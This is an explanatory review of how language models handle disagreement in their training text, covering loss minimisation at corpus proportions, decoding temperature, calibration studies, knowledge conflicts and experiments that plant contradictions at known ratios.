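# Whether Language Models Turn Disagreement in Their Training Text into Uncertainty or Settle on the Majority Answer

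## Kinds of disagreement in training text and the ways a model could reflect it

Corpus disagreement occurs when the text a language model learns from contains incompatible claims about the same fact. Suppose that 70% of the texts that mention a minor composer's year of birth give 1871 and the other 30% give 1872. A person who read all of those texts would probably notice the conflict and might answer "1871, though some sources have 1872". Whether a language model retains any trace of the conflict is an empirical question.

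A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, an algorithm runs the network over an enormous collection of text, the corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody labels the statements as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this stage as learning the distribution of language in a corpus that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The result is a base model. Developers usually train it further, to follow instructions and earn rewards, which produces a post-trained model.

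Given the words "The composer's year of birth is", a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, perhaps 0.70 to 1871 and 0.30 to 1872. These probabilities are its output distribution, and a decoding method turns them into a reply. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, so about three replies in ten give 1872. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so every reply gives 1871, just as it would if 1871 had a probability of 0.99. A model that always answers 1871 may therefore still assign substantial probability to 1872.

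### Changed facts, disputes and errors

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia, a standard ingredient of training text, contradict another statement there. They drew 700 facts at random and had a language model search the rest of the encyclopaedia for contradictions. The model flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23. In a separate collection of confirmed contradictions, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. One Wikipedia table dates the dukedom of Châtellerault to 1492, the year the duke was born, but he received the title in 1515.

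Conflict is probably more common on the open web. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), cites a finding that Google searches return conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. Neither figure measures how the assertions divide between the versions, so the 70/30 split is an illustration, not an estimate.

The disagreement over the composer's birth year comes from an error, but texts also disagree because the world has changed. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men, who were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. Texts from those four years still call Argentina the champions. The outdated answer can easily be the majority one, because people had years to write it while it was true.

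Other disagreements are between viewpoints, such as whether unlimited vacation benefits employees or whether paracetamol works better than a placebo (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *DRAGged into Conflicts*). These disagreements can arise without anyone making a mistake, and if 70% of the texts favor one side, that may only mean that side writes more.

Errors in training text can be independent or shared. Suppose 70 writers out of a hundred correctly give a year as 1871 and 30 get it wrong. If the 30 each mistype it independently, their errors scatter over years such as 1817, 1872 and 1781. If they all copy one faulty reference book, they repeat the same error. The correct year leads each wrong one by about 23 to 1 when the errors are spread evenly over ten years, but by only 2.3 to 1 when there is a single repeated error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*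 (2026) warns that experimenters who compare the right answer with one wrong answer at a time can mistake the larger lead for a preference for truth. It hypothesizes that training accommodates unpredictable errors less easily than predictable ones, so a coherent false system would not be filtered out. If every text repeats the same falsehood, there is no disagreement for a model to reflect.

It is hard to say how often each kind occurs in training text. Cattan and colleagues' annotators sorted the Google results for 458 queries and found 115 cases of conflicting opinions, 62 of outdated information and only 5 of misinformation. But the team had chosen the queries to elicit conflicts, and it suspects that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top results. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same categories but relies on planted misinformation.

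### Questions with several right answers

Some answers differ without conflicting. "CI" in police usage can mean Confidential Informant or Circle Inspector, and both are correct. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city, so the question is underspecified. Cattan and colleagues classify both cases as complementary information. Their test is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once, which is impossible with answers such as 1871 and 1872.

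The distinction matters because many experiments on uncertainty use such questions as stand-ins for real disagreement. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three forms each: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one too vague to answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, also use ambiguous questions. These questions are convenient because listing the valid answers to a question is far easier than counting every assertion in a corpus.

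These results apply only partly to sources that contradict each other. Goloburda and colleagues cite an observation that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls, while the valid answers' combined probability stays about the same. This is good evidence that models can divide probability among several answers they have learned. It is not evidence about what happens when one of the answers is false, because the texts behind these questions do not contradict each other. Giving only one answer also matters more when sources disagree. Either faction of the Civil War is an acceptable answer, but a reader who is told only "1871" doesn't learn that sources disagree.

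### Four possible outcomes

A model trained on the composer's texts might give 1871 a probability of 0.70 and 1872 a probability of 0.30. This is frequency matching, in which each version's probability equals its share of the assertions, and in the ideal case the training objective favours exactly this. The model might instead show collapse, giving 1871 a probability of 0.98, far above its share of the texts.

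Answers may also depend on the source. Suppose that the 70% are newspaper articles and the 30% are entries in specialist dictionaries of music. A model could then complete a newspaper-style sentence with 1871 and a dictionary-style entry with 1872 almost every time. Any single prompt would look like a collapse, but averaging over prompts in the proportions of the corpus would give probabilities near 70/30 again. The model would be matching frequencies within each type of source, which an experimenter who tries only one wording will miss. Language can also act as a cue. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), reports that models hold partly separate sets of facts for different languages.

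The last possibility is a separate internal sign of dispute. A network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question, might differ between disputed and undisputed facts even where the answers look equally sure. Such a sign could accompany frequency matching, collapse or source-dependent answers, so finding it would not exclude any of them. Activations plausibly hold more information than the reply shows. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, recovered correct facts more often than the same model's generated answers did, with a gap of 40%.

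### Where to look, and how to measure spread

The output distribution is the most direct place to look, and entropy is the usual summary of how spread out it is. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero when one answer has all the probability and, for two answers, reaches its maximum of one bit at 50/50. With illustrative probabilities, the composer's case looks like this:

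| Outcome | Probability of 1871 | Probability of 1872 | Entropy | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 bits | 1871 |
| Collapse | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 1871 |
| Source-dependent, newspaper-style prompt | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 1871 |
| Source-dependent, dictionary-style prompt | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 1872 |

Spreading errors across more wrong answers raises entropy even when the majority share stays the same. If 70% of texts give the correct year and ten wrong years split the other 30% equally, a frequency-matching model has an entropy of 1.88 bits, compared with 0.88 bits if the 30% all give the same wrong year.

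Free-form replies complicate the calculation, because "1871" and "He was born in 1871" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to handle this. Several answers are sampled, those that mean the same thing are grouped, and the entropy is computed over the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups two answers if each implies the other, and generally uses ten samples per question. The method can fail on dates. In one of the paper's examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so registered uncertainty where there was none. Ten samples can also miss rare answers, and an answer with a probability of 0.05 will be absent from all ten about 60% of the time.

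Greedy answers are the easiest to collect and, as the table shows, the least informative, although changes in them across prompts can expose source-dependence. Stated confidence, given in words or numbers in the model's reply, need not follow the probabilities at all. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a test of small base models in English and Japanese that counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps" in 30 samples per question. The models hedged no more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, and the paper attributes the amount of hedging to the style of the training text. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia seldom hedges because Wikipedia seldom does. The test used only 10 to 30 questions per language and could have missed a modest difference, but its result is reason enough to measure stated confidence separately. The remaining place to look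 for disagreement is the model's internal activations, which requires access to the network itself.

### Matching the corpus and being right

A model that gives 1871 a probability of 0.70 matches the corpus exactly, even if the composer was born in 1872. Kalai and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that the training text has no errors, so a model that matched it exactly would make no errors either. Without that assumption, matching this corpus exactly produces a wrong birth year in 30% of sampled answers if 1871 is correct, and in 70% if 1872 is.

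A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. This can't be measured on a single birth year, so suppose the texts split 70/30 on each of a thousand facts. If the majority version is right on 700 of them, a frequency-matching model is calibrated. If the majority is right on 900, that model is underconfident, and one that partly collapsed, to 0.90, would be better calibrated but fit the corpus worse. Greedy decoding would get 900 of those facts right, while sampling from the frequency-matching model would get only about 660. If many of the facts have changed recently and the majority is right on just 400, frequency matching is overconfident and collapse is worse. Collapse therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it leaves probabilities that no longer show the texts disagreed.

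Statisticians commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which is inherent in the task or the data, and epistemic, which comes from a gap in knowledge that more learning could in principle close. The composer's birth year fits this scheme awkwardly. He was born in one particular year, so the fact itself isn't random, but a frequency-matching model would stay just as divided after training on more text with the same 70/30 split. Relative to the corpus, the spread is therefore aleatoric, because the texts give more than one answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) ties aleatoric uncertainty mainly to data and lists conflicting and outdated information among the sources of uncertainty in training text. Goloburda and colleagues object that the distinction suits language poorly, since several valid answers are not noise and a user can clear up an ambiguous question.

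Epistemic uncertainty is spread or error in a model's output due to what the model has failed to learn. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that ignorance tends to flatten the output distribution. A disagreement that the model has learned well tends to flatten it too. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 have an entropy of 0.88 bits whether they come from ignorance or from learned disagreement.

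### Conflict in memory and conflict with a document

Researchers usually call these problems knowledge conflicts. Xu and colleagues distinguish context-memory conflict, where something in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training; inter-context conflict, where documents in the prompt contradict each other; and intra-memory conflict, where the model answers the same question differently when it is reworded. *ConflictBank* (2024) calls the conflicts inside a model's memory "embedded". In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) look for intra-memory conflict using real facts that have changed or are disputed.

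Xu and colleagues attribute intra-memory conflict mainly to inconsistent training text, but corpus disagreement and intra-memory conflict can each occur without the other. A model that gives 1871 in response to every paraphrase of a question shows no intra-memory conflict, even if 30% of its training texts gave 1872. Conversely, random sampling or a superficial association between words can make a model's answers vary on a fact about which all the texts agree. There is also little research on intra-memory conflict. Only one of the eleven datasets in the survey's overview concerns it, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) still counts only two notable studies of it.

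Researchers have studied context-memory conflict far more, partly because it is easy to create. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts that made a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. This kind of test shows whether a statement in the prompt overrides a model's memory, but not whether that memory already held conflicting answers.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) is an early study of inter-context conflict, mainly in Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that answers a question from up to 100 retrieved Wikipedia passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi replaced the correct answer with another name or date in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the passages that contained it. When they altered half of those passages, the system gave the original answer to 52% of questions drawn from Google searches and the substitute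 to 25%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contradictions affect the model's confidence "only marginally". On the same set of questions, the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell in 48% of cases when they had altered a quarter of the relevant passages, and in 52% when they had altered all of them. On a second set, of trivia questions, the figure rose from 62% to 74%, a larger change. The measure counts how often confidence fell, not how far. They also trained a separate program to detect conflicts and withhold the answer. It reached 98.6% accuracy on substitutions like those in its training data, but only 13.6% on questions where the rival answers came from different readings of the question.

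## What next-token training rewards when texts disagree

Each time training reaches a text that gives the composer's year of birth, the model assigns probabilities to 1871 and 1872, and the text contains one of them. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 0.5 and 4.61 nats for 0.01 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over the corpus.

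### Why the loss is lowest at the corpus proportions

Suppose the model gives 1871 a probability of q and 1872 the remaining 1 − q. The penalty is −ln q on the 70% of texts that have 1871 and −ln(1 − q) on the other 30%, so the average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q). Setting it to zero gives 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, or q = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its lowest point.

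Predicting (0.7, 0.3) gives an average loss of 0.611 nats. Predicting (0.99, 0.01) gives about 1.39, more than twice as much, because 1872 appears in three texts out of ten and the loss is 4.61 each time. Even an uninformed prediction of (0.5, 0.5) does better, at 0.693. A model that gave 1872 no probability would have an infinite loss. The training objective of a base model therefore heavily penalises collapse onto the majority answer.

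The result holds for any number of versions. If their shares of the texts are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the model's probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, then

−Σ sᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ + Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the texts, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of proportions. Because ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ sᵢ ln(qᵢ/sᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − sᵢ), which is at most zero. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every qᵢ equals sᵢ. For the composer, the entropy is 0.611 nats (the 0.88 bits given earlier), and the (0.99, 0.01) model adds 0.78 nats of divergence. Tomov and colleagues use the same identity to define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy and epistemic uncertainty as the divergence.

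A network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If q is the probability it gives to 1871, each training text with 1871 raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − q, and each text with 1872 lowers it in proportion to q. At q = 0.99, seventy texts with 1871 push the score up by 0.01 each, a total of 0.7, while thirty with 1872 push it down by 0.99 each, a total of 29.7. The probability therefore falls until the two totals are equal at q = 0.7, where both are 21.

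The same minimum applies if the year, or any other answer, spans several tokens, because the logarithm of the whole answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. The relevant shares are those among texts with the same preceding context, so a model can lower its loss further by using cues about the source, as a later section describes.

The objective also gives no extra reward for reporting the dispute. If 2% of the texts say "1871 or 1872", the ideal model gives that wording a probability of 2%.

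### How decoding brings the majority answer back

A model that has learned 70/30 perfectly will still say 1871 every time under greedy decoding. Many systems use a compromise between greedy decoding and plain sampling, controlled by a number called the temperature, T. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

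At temperature T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares them, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or about 84% to 16%. At T = 0.25, it raises them to the fourth power, giving odds of 2,401 to 81, or about 97% to 3%.

| Decoding | 1871 | 1872 | Chance of seeing 1872 at least once in ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 70% | 30% | 97% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 81% |
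| Sampling, T = 0.25 | 97% | 3% | 28% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one of ten replies gives a year other than 1871. With plain sampling, this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Someone who asks ten times will therefore almost certainly see both answers, but a single reply has no sign that another year was possible.

Low temperatures produce replies that look like collapse even though the model's distribution hasn't changed. An experimenter who knows the temperature and has enough replies can calculate the original 70/30 split from the reply frequencies, but this isn't possible with greedy replies.

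### Why training misses the corpus proportions

The derivation identifies the best possible distribution, but training may not reach it. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach corpus proportions, even with unlimited data. They estimated the proportions by counting statements in English Wikipedia. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna. The models' distributions were closer to these proportions, on average, when the answers had more mentions. Although these questions have several right answers rather than conflicting ones, the result suggests that models match the proportions least well for rarely mentioned facts.

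**Few mentions.** A model that has learned almost nothing about the composer predicts the year from what it has learned about composers in general. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in small networks trained on invented biographies. The networks quickly learned the overall distribution of each attribute, such as how common each birthplace was, then stopped improving for a while before they began to learn which value belonged to which person. This plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. A model at this stage would spread its probability over many plausible years and give 1871 much less than 0.70. It might not stay that uncertain, because the networks made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen as soon as they started to learn individual facts. The model could therefore end up giving high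 probability to one arbitrary year for a composer who is scarcely mentioned.

The order of the texts matters too. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo, an open model with published training data, and inserted passages about fictional entities. The probability of the right completion jumped after each insertion, then declined as training moved on to other text. They inserted no contradictions, but this decline probably has two effects when texts disagree. If there are only a few mentions, the version seen last has an advantage. The majority version also benefits, because mentions of a minority version are further apart and more of each gain fades before the next one arrives.

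A network can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the loss most for the space it takes up. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack. They trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text and found that recall jumped once biographies passed a certain share of the mixture. A model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of the facts at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters trained on each biography about 3,000 times, in a mixture with 20% biographies, and still recalled almost none of the facts.

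The knapsack argument also applies to facts with two versions. Suppose there are fifty plausible birth years for the composer, and 70% of the texts give 1871 while the other 30% give 1872. A model with no information about the composer has a loss of ln 50, or 3.91 nats. Storing the 70% share for 1871, and spreading the rest evenly over the other 49 years, reduces the loss to 1.78. Also storing that the remaining 30% all belongs to 1872 reduces it to 0.61. The first item saves 2.13 nats and the second 1.17, so a model with room for only one should store the first. The probability it gives 1872 then falls to 0.6%, but the probability of 1871 stays at 70%, because going higher would raise the loss. On this reasoning, limited capacity erases the minority version without making the model more confident in the majority one. Gu and colleagues found that larger models have lower thresholds, so they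 should retain minority versions more often.

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, passages repeated word for word produced larger immediate gains than paraphrased ones, but the model forgot them faster, and both ended at a similar level. With paraphrased passages, the model improved almost as much on reworded test sentences as on the original wording, while exact repeats left a wider gap. If the 1872 texts all copy one sentence while the 1871 texts vary, a question in fresh wording should therefore favour 1871, and a prompt that starts with the copied sentence should favour 1872.

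Varied wording can also make greedy decoding output the minority answer. Suppose 25% of the texts continue with "1871", 25% with "March 1871", 20% with "spring 1871" and the other 30% with just "1872". A greedy decoder will output "1872", the most common single continuation, even though 70% of the texts give 1871 and the model has matched the corpus exactly.

Web text contains a lot of copying. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Each copy counts in the training loss like any other text, so when texts disagree, a claim in widely copied boilerplate gets a larger share of the model's probability than the number of independent writers would justify.

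Copying may also make a model favour repeated text more strongly than frequency matching would. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from several models and searched it for exact passages from the training data. A passage that occurred ten times in training came out about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, rather than the ten times expected from proportional behaviour. This difference need not mean extreme collapse, because the passages were typically 100 characters long and small changes in each token's probability multiply over a long string. If such a passage has 25 tokens, a thousandfold difference requires each token to be only about 32% more probable on average. A birth year is one or two tokens long, so its probability could be distorted far less.

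The effect of repeating training examples can depend on when the repetition happens. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, repeated a random 5% of their training examples up to ten times while further training small language models on invented biographies. This concentrated probability on well-learned statements, and false statements fell by about 40% in one model. In two GPT-2 models, repetition helped only at the start of training and hurt at the end. The data contained no contradictions, but if texts disagreed and only one version were repeated this way, the model would probably assign that version too much probability.

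Developers commonly remove duplicates, which can reverse the majority. Suppose that 60 of the composer's 70 texts with 1871 are copies of a single encyclopaedia article. Removing the extra copies leaves 11 texts with 1871 and 30 with 1872, so 1872 now has 73% of the total. Deduplication is often incomplete. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that it reduced verbatim memorisation for passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not for those repeated more often, possibly because near-copies remained. Filtering for quality and giving extra weight to selected sources also shift the proportions towards the claims in the favoured sources. Any proportions a model could match are therefore those of its training mixture, which may differ a good deal from those of the web.

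**Generalisation from other facts.** A network uses the same parameters for millions of facts, so its answer about one person can depend on texts about other people. If sources disagree about whether a composer was born in Vienna or Graz, Vienna might gain probability just because many other composers were born there. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in about 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the entity the model named was more popular than the correct one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to fail on questions with obscure answers, and most alternatives to an obscure answer are more popular.

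*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a related effect, in which frequent knowledge displaces rarer knowledge that shares some of its wording. If the composer had a famous namesake born in 1872, texts about the namesake could raise the probability of 1872, the minority year. Generalisation favours the answer that is common in texts about other subjects, which will often be the majority version but can be the minority version or one that no text about the composer contains.

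### Whether base models are calibrated over meanings

How well base models do in practice has to be measured, because there are so many distortions in different directions. The older evidence is mostly about single tokens. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often each was right. But a free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so good probabilities for tokens don't guarantee good ones for facts.

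In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models' probabilities for meanings are calibrated. They asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, grouped the replies by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, though they got fewer answers right.

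Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the same loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Reducing the probability of its most likely answer whenever its confidence is 70% would lower the loss, and training should already have made such a simple adjustment. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss. The claim that real training makes these adjustments is a conjecture with partial theoretical support. It depends on the model being able to predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will divide between meanings.

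Calibration indeed failed when base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, where the answer isn't predictable in advance. The most common answer was nearly always right, but too few of the samples agreed with it, so the models were underconfident. In another test, on grade-school mathematics, the models that could more easily learn to predict their own distribution of answers were also better calibrated. Post-training, covered in a later section, often breaks calibration too.

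These results make wholesale collapse in base models unlikely. If models routinely turned 70/30 disagreements into 99% confidence, and the majority was right about 70% of the time, they would show up as overconfident. But calibration is a much weaker property than frequency matching. Suppose the texts split 90/10 on half of a set of facts and 50/50 on the other half, and each version is correct as often as the texts assert it. A model that gave 0.70 to its top answer every time would be right on 70% of the facts, so it would be perfectly calibrated without matching the corpus on any of them. The main measurements also cover only the top answer, so they don't show whether the remaining 30% goes to 1872 or to years that no text mentions. Experiments that plant contradictions at known ratios, such as those in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, are better suited to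 these questions.

Facts that most texts get wrong are also a problem. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the correct answers don't follow the distribution of the training text.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the probabilities of Pythia, a family of open base models, with the shares of people who completed a sentence with each word. The probabilities and shares correlated, but models of every size misallocated probability among the words people chose. This doesn't refute the idea that models match the frequencies in their training text, because the study compared them with people's completions instead.

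### What the hallucination theorems say about contradictions

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model will generate false statements about arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, at a rate close to or above the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in training. The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, so it doesn't cover facts on which the texts contradict each other. The paper also finds no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts seen more than once, but this too applies only when the repeated statements are correct.

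The reasoning is that the number of facts seen only once indicates how many true facts the model has never seen. A calibrated model must reserve some probability for unseen statements, and because it can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, most of the unseen statements it generates are false. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless there is an extra assumption about how probability is distributed over unseen facts. In simple word-pair models that Miao and Kearns trained on film facts, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%.

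In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues generalise the theorem by relating generation to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its error rate on that task, minus a correction for miscalibration and a second correction that is small when false statements far outnumber true ones. This version covers prompts and answers of "I don't know", but like the original, it assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues discuss errors copied from the corpus under "garbage in, garbage out", where they remark that such errors may raise error rates above the bounds but don't analyse them formally. The composer's birth year belongs in this category, and neither version counts as a fact seen once, since both appear many times.

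## Experiments that plant contradictions at known ratios

Nobody knows how often the web asserts each version of a disputed fact, but experimenters can set the ratio by writing the training text themselves. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions, half of which were wrong. Krestnikov has since withdrawn several claims from the first version of the paper because they relied on a comparison that favours the right answer even when the model has no preference for it.

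### The same problem solved correctly and wrongly

The main corpora each contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution that contains an error. Both solutions have the same format, which matters because models can favour the more formal of two conflicting texts. The main experiments use models with between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, and later runs use models with up to 3.08 billion.

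Krestnikov compared random errors with a consistent false rule. For example, the correct way to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x is to multiply out to 6x + 15 and then subtract 4x to get 2x + 15. A random error changes one step unpredictably and might give 2x + 11. A consistent false rule produces the same mistake in every problem of its type. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the solution goes through 6x + 5 and ends at 2x + 5. A model can learn to predict the false rule's wrong answer from the problem, but not the wrong answer a random error gives.

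### Why pairwise tests favour the truth

Researchers usually test which answer a model prefers by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct and the other half are split equally among four errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct solution is then four times as probable as any one error, even though wrong answers together get half the probability. With N equally common errors, each gets 0.5/N, so the correct solution is more probable than any one error whenever N is at least two.

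In Krestnikov's main corpora, each problem comes with only one particular error, and a model that had memorised every text would give that error a probability of 0.5. But a model can learn what errors look like without remembering which one belongs to which problem. It then divides the 0.5 among all the plausible errors, so the one in the corpus gets a low probability.

Krestnikov's corrected measure is the correct solution's share of the probability on all the candidates:

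share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-writing program could have produced for that problem, an average of 12 per problem. In the example with four errors, the correct solution's share is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. A model that matches the training frequencies would give 50% however many errors are possible, so a higher figure indicates a preference for the correct solution.

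### A modest preference against random errors

The table gives the results on the main corpora, in per cent. "Pairs won" is the share of problems on which the correct solution had a higher average log-probability per token than the error in the corpus.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share against the one error in the corpus | Pairs won | Share, consistent false rule | The same, equal lengths only |
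|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, the model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against all possible random errors, nine points more than the 50% that frequency matching would give. Comparing the correct solution only with the error in the corpus gives 77.6%, which makes the preference look three times as large. Even at 59%, the model is far from collapsing onto one answer, since a 59/41 split has an entropy of 0.98 bits and the maximum for two answers is 1 bit.

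The smaller models score well below 50% against random errors, but this doesn't show that they prefer falsehood. On a related corpus with no errors, where the share should be 100%, the model with 86 million parameters scored 99.7% and the one with 3.5 million only 64.1%. The smallest models put a good deal of probability on wrong answers they have never seen, apparently because they can't do the arithmetic. On a second corpus, where each problem has either a correct or a wrong solution but not both, the share was 50.2% at 3.5 million parameters, 57.6% at 12 million and 59.4% at 86 million. The preference for correct answers at 86 million parameters is therefore about the same size on both corpora, but the results differ on whether smaller models have one.

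Against a consistent false rule, the correct solution gets slightly less than half the probability at every size. The false solutions are a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. When Krestnikov counted only problems with solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. Each problem here has only one false solution, so the probability of a false answer isn't divided among several alternatives, and the models come close to the 50/50 split in the training text.

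These shares are all averages over many problems. An average of 50% could mean that the model is evenly split on each problem, or that it is nearly certain of the right answer on half of them and of the wrong answer on the other half. The training loss makes the second pattern unlikely for problems the model has often seen solved both ways, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

Krestnikov also trained models with 86 million parameters on text in which each problem's correct solution appeared as often as each of one, two or four different random errors. Frequency matching would give the correct solution 50%, 33.3% and 20% of the probability. The measured shares were 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, or 57.3%, 40.9% and 31.4% on problems with solutions of equal length. (The 56.3% figure is lower than the earlier 59.0% because this test included problems that the main one had filtered out.) With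 four errors, the correct solution got roughly a third of the probability, and the errors together got about two thirds. Krestnikov's interpretation is that the preference for the correct solution doesn't shrink as errors multiply, which is the safest reading with only two training runs per setting.

Greedy decoding can make this modest preference look much larger. When the wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can be the most probable one even with well under half of the probability. The models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule.

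### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

The paper started from the idea that training compresses text, so a model should prefer whichever system of answers takes less space to describe. Random errors take more space because the model must memorise each one separately, while a single false rule is as compact as a true one. The main evidence in the first version came from corpora with several false rules, where the program picked one at random for each problem. The model preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. Krestnikov had attributed this rise to the extra space the model needed to store which rule applied to which problem.

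The effect disappears in the corrected share, which was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The jump in pairs won came from dividing the probability of a false answer among more answers.

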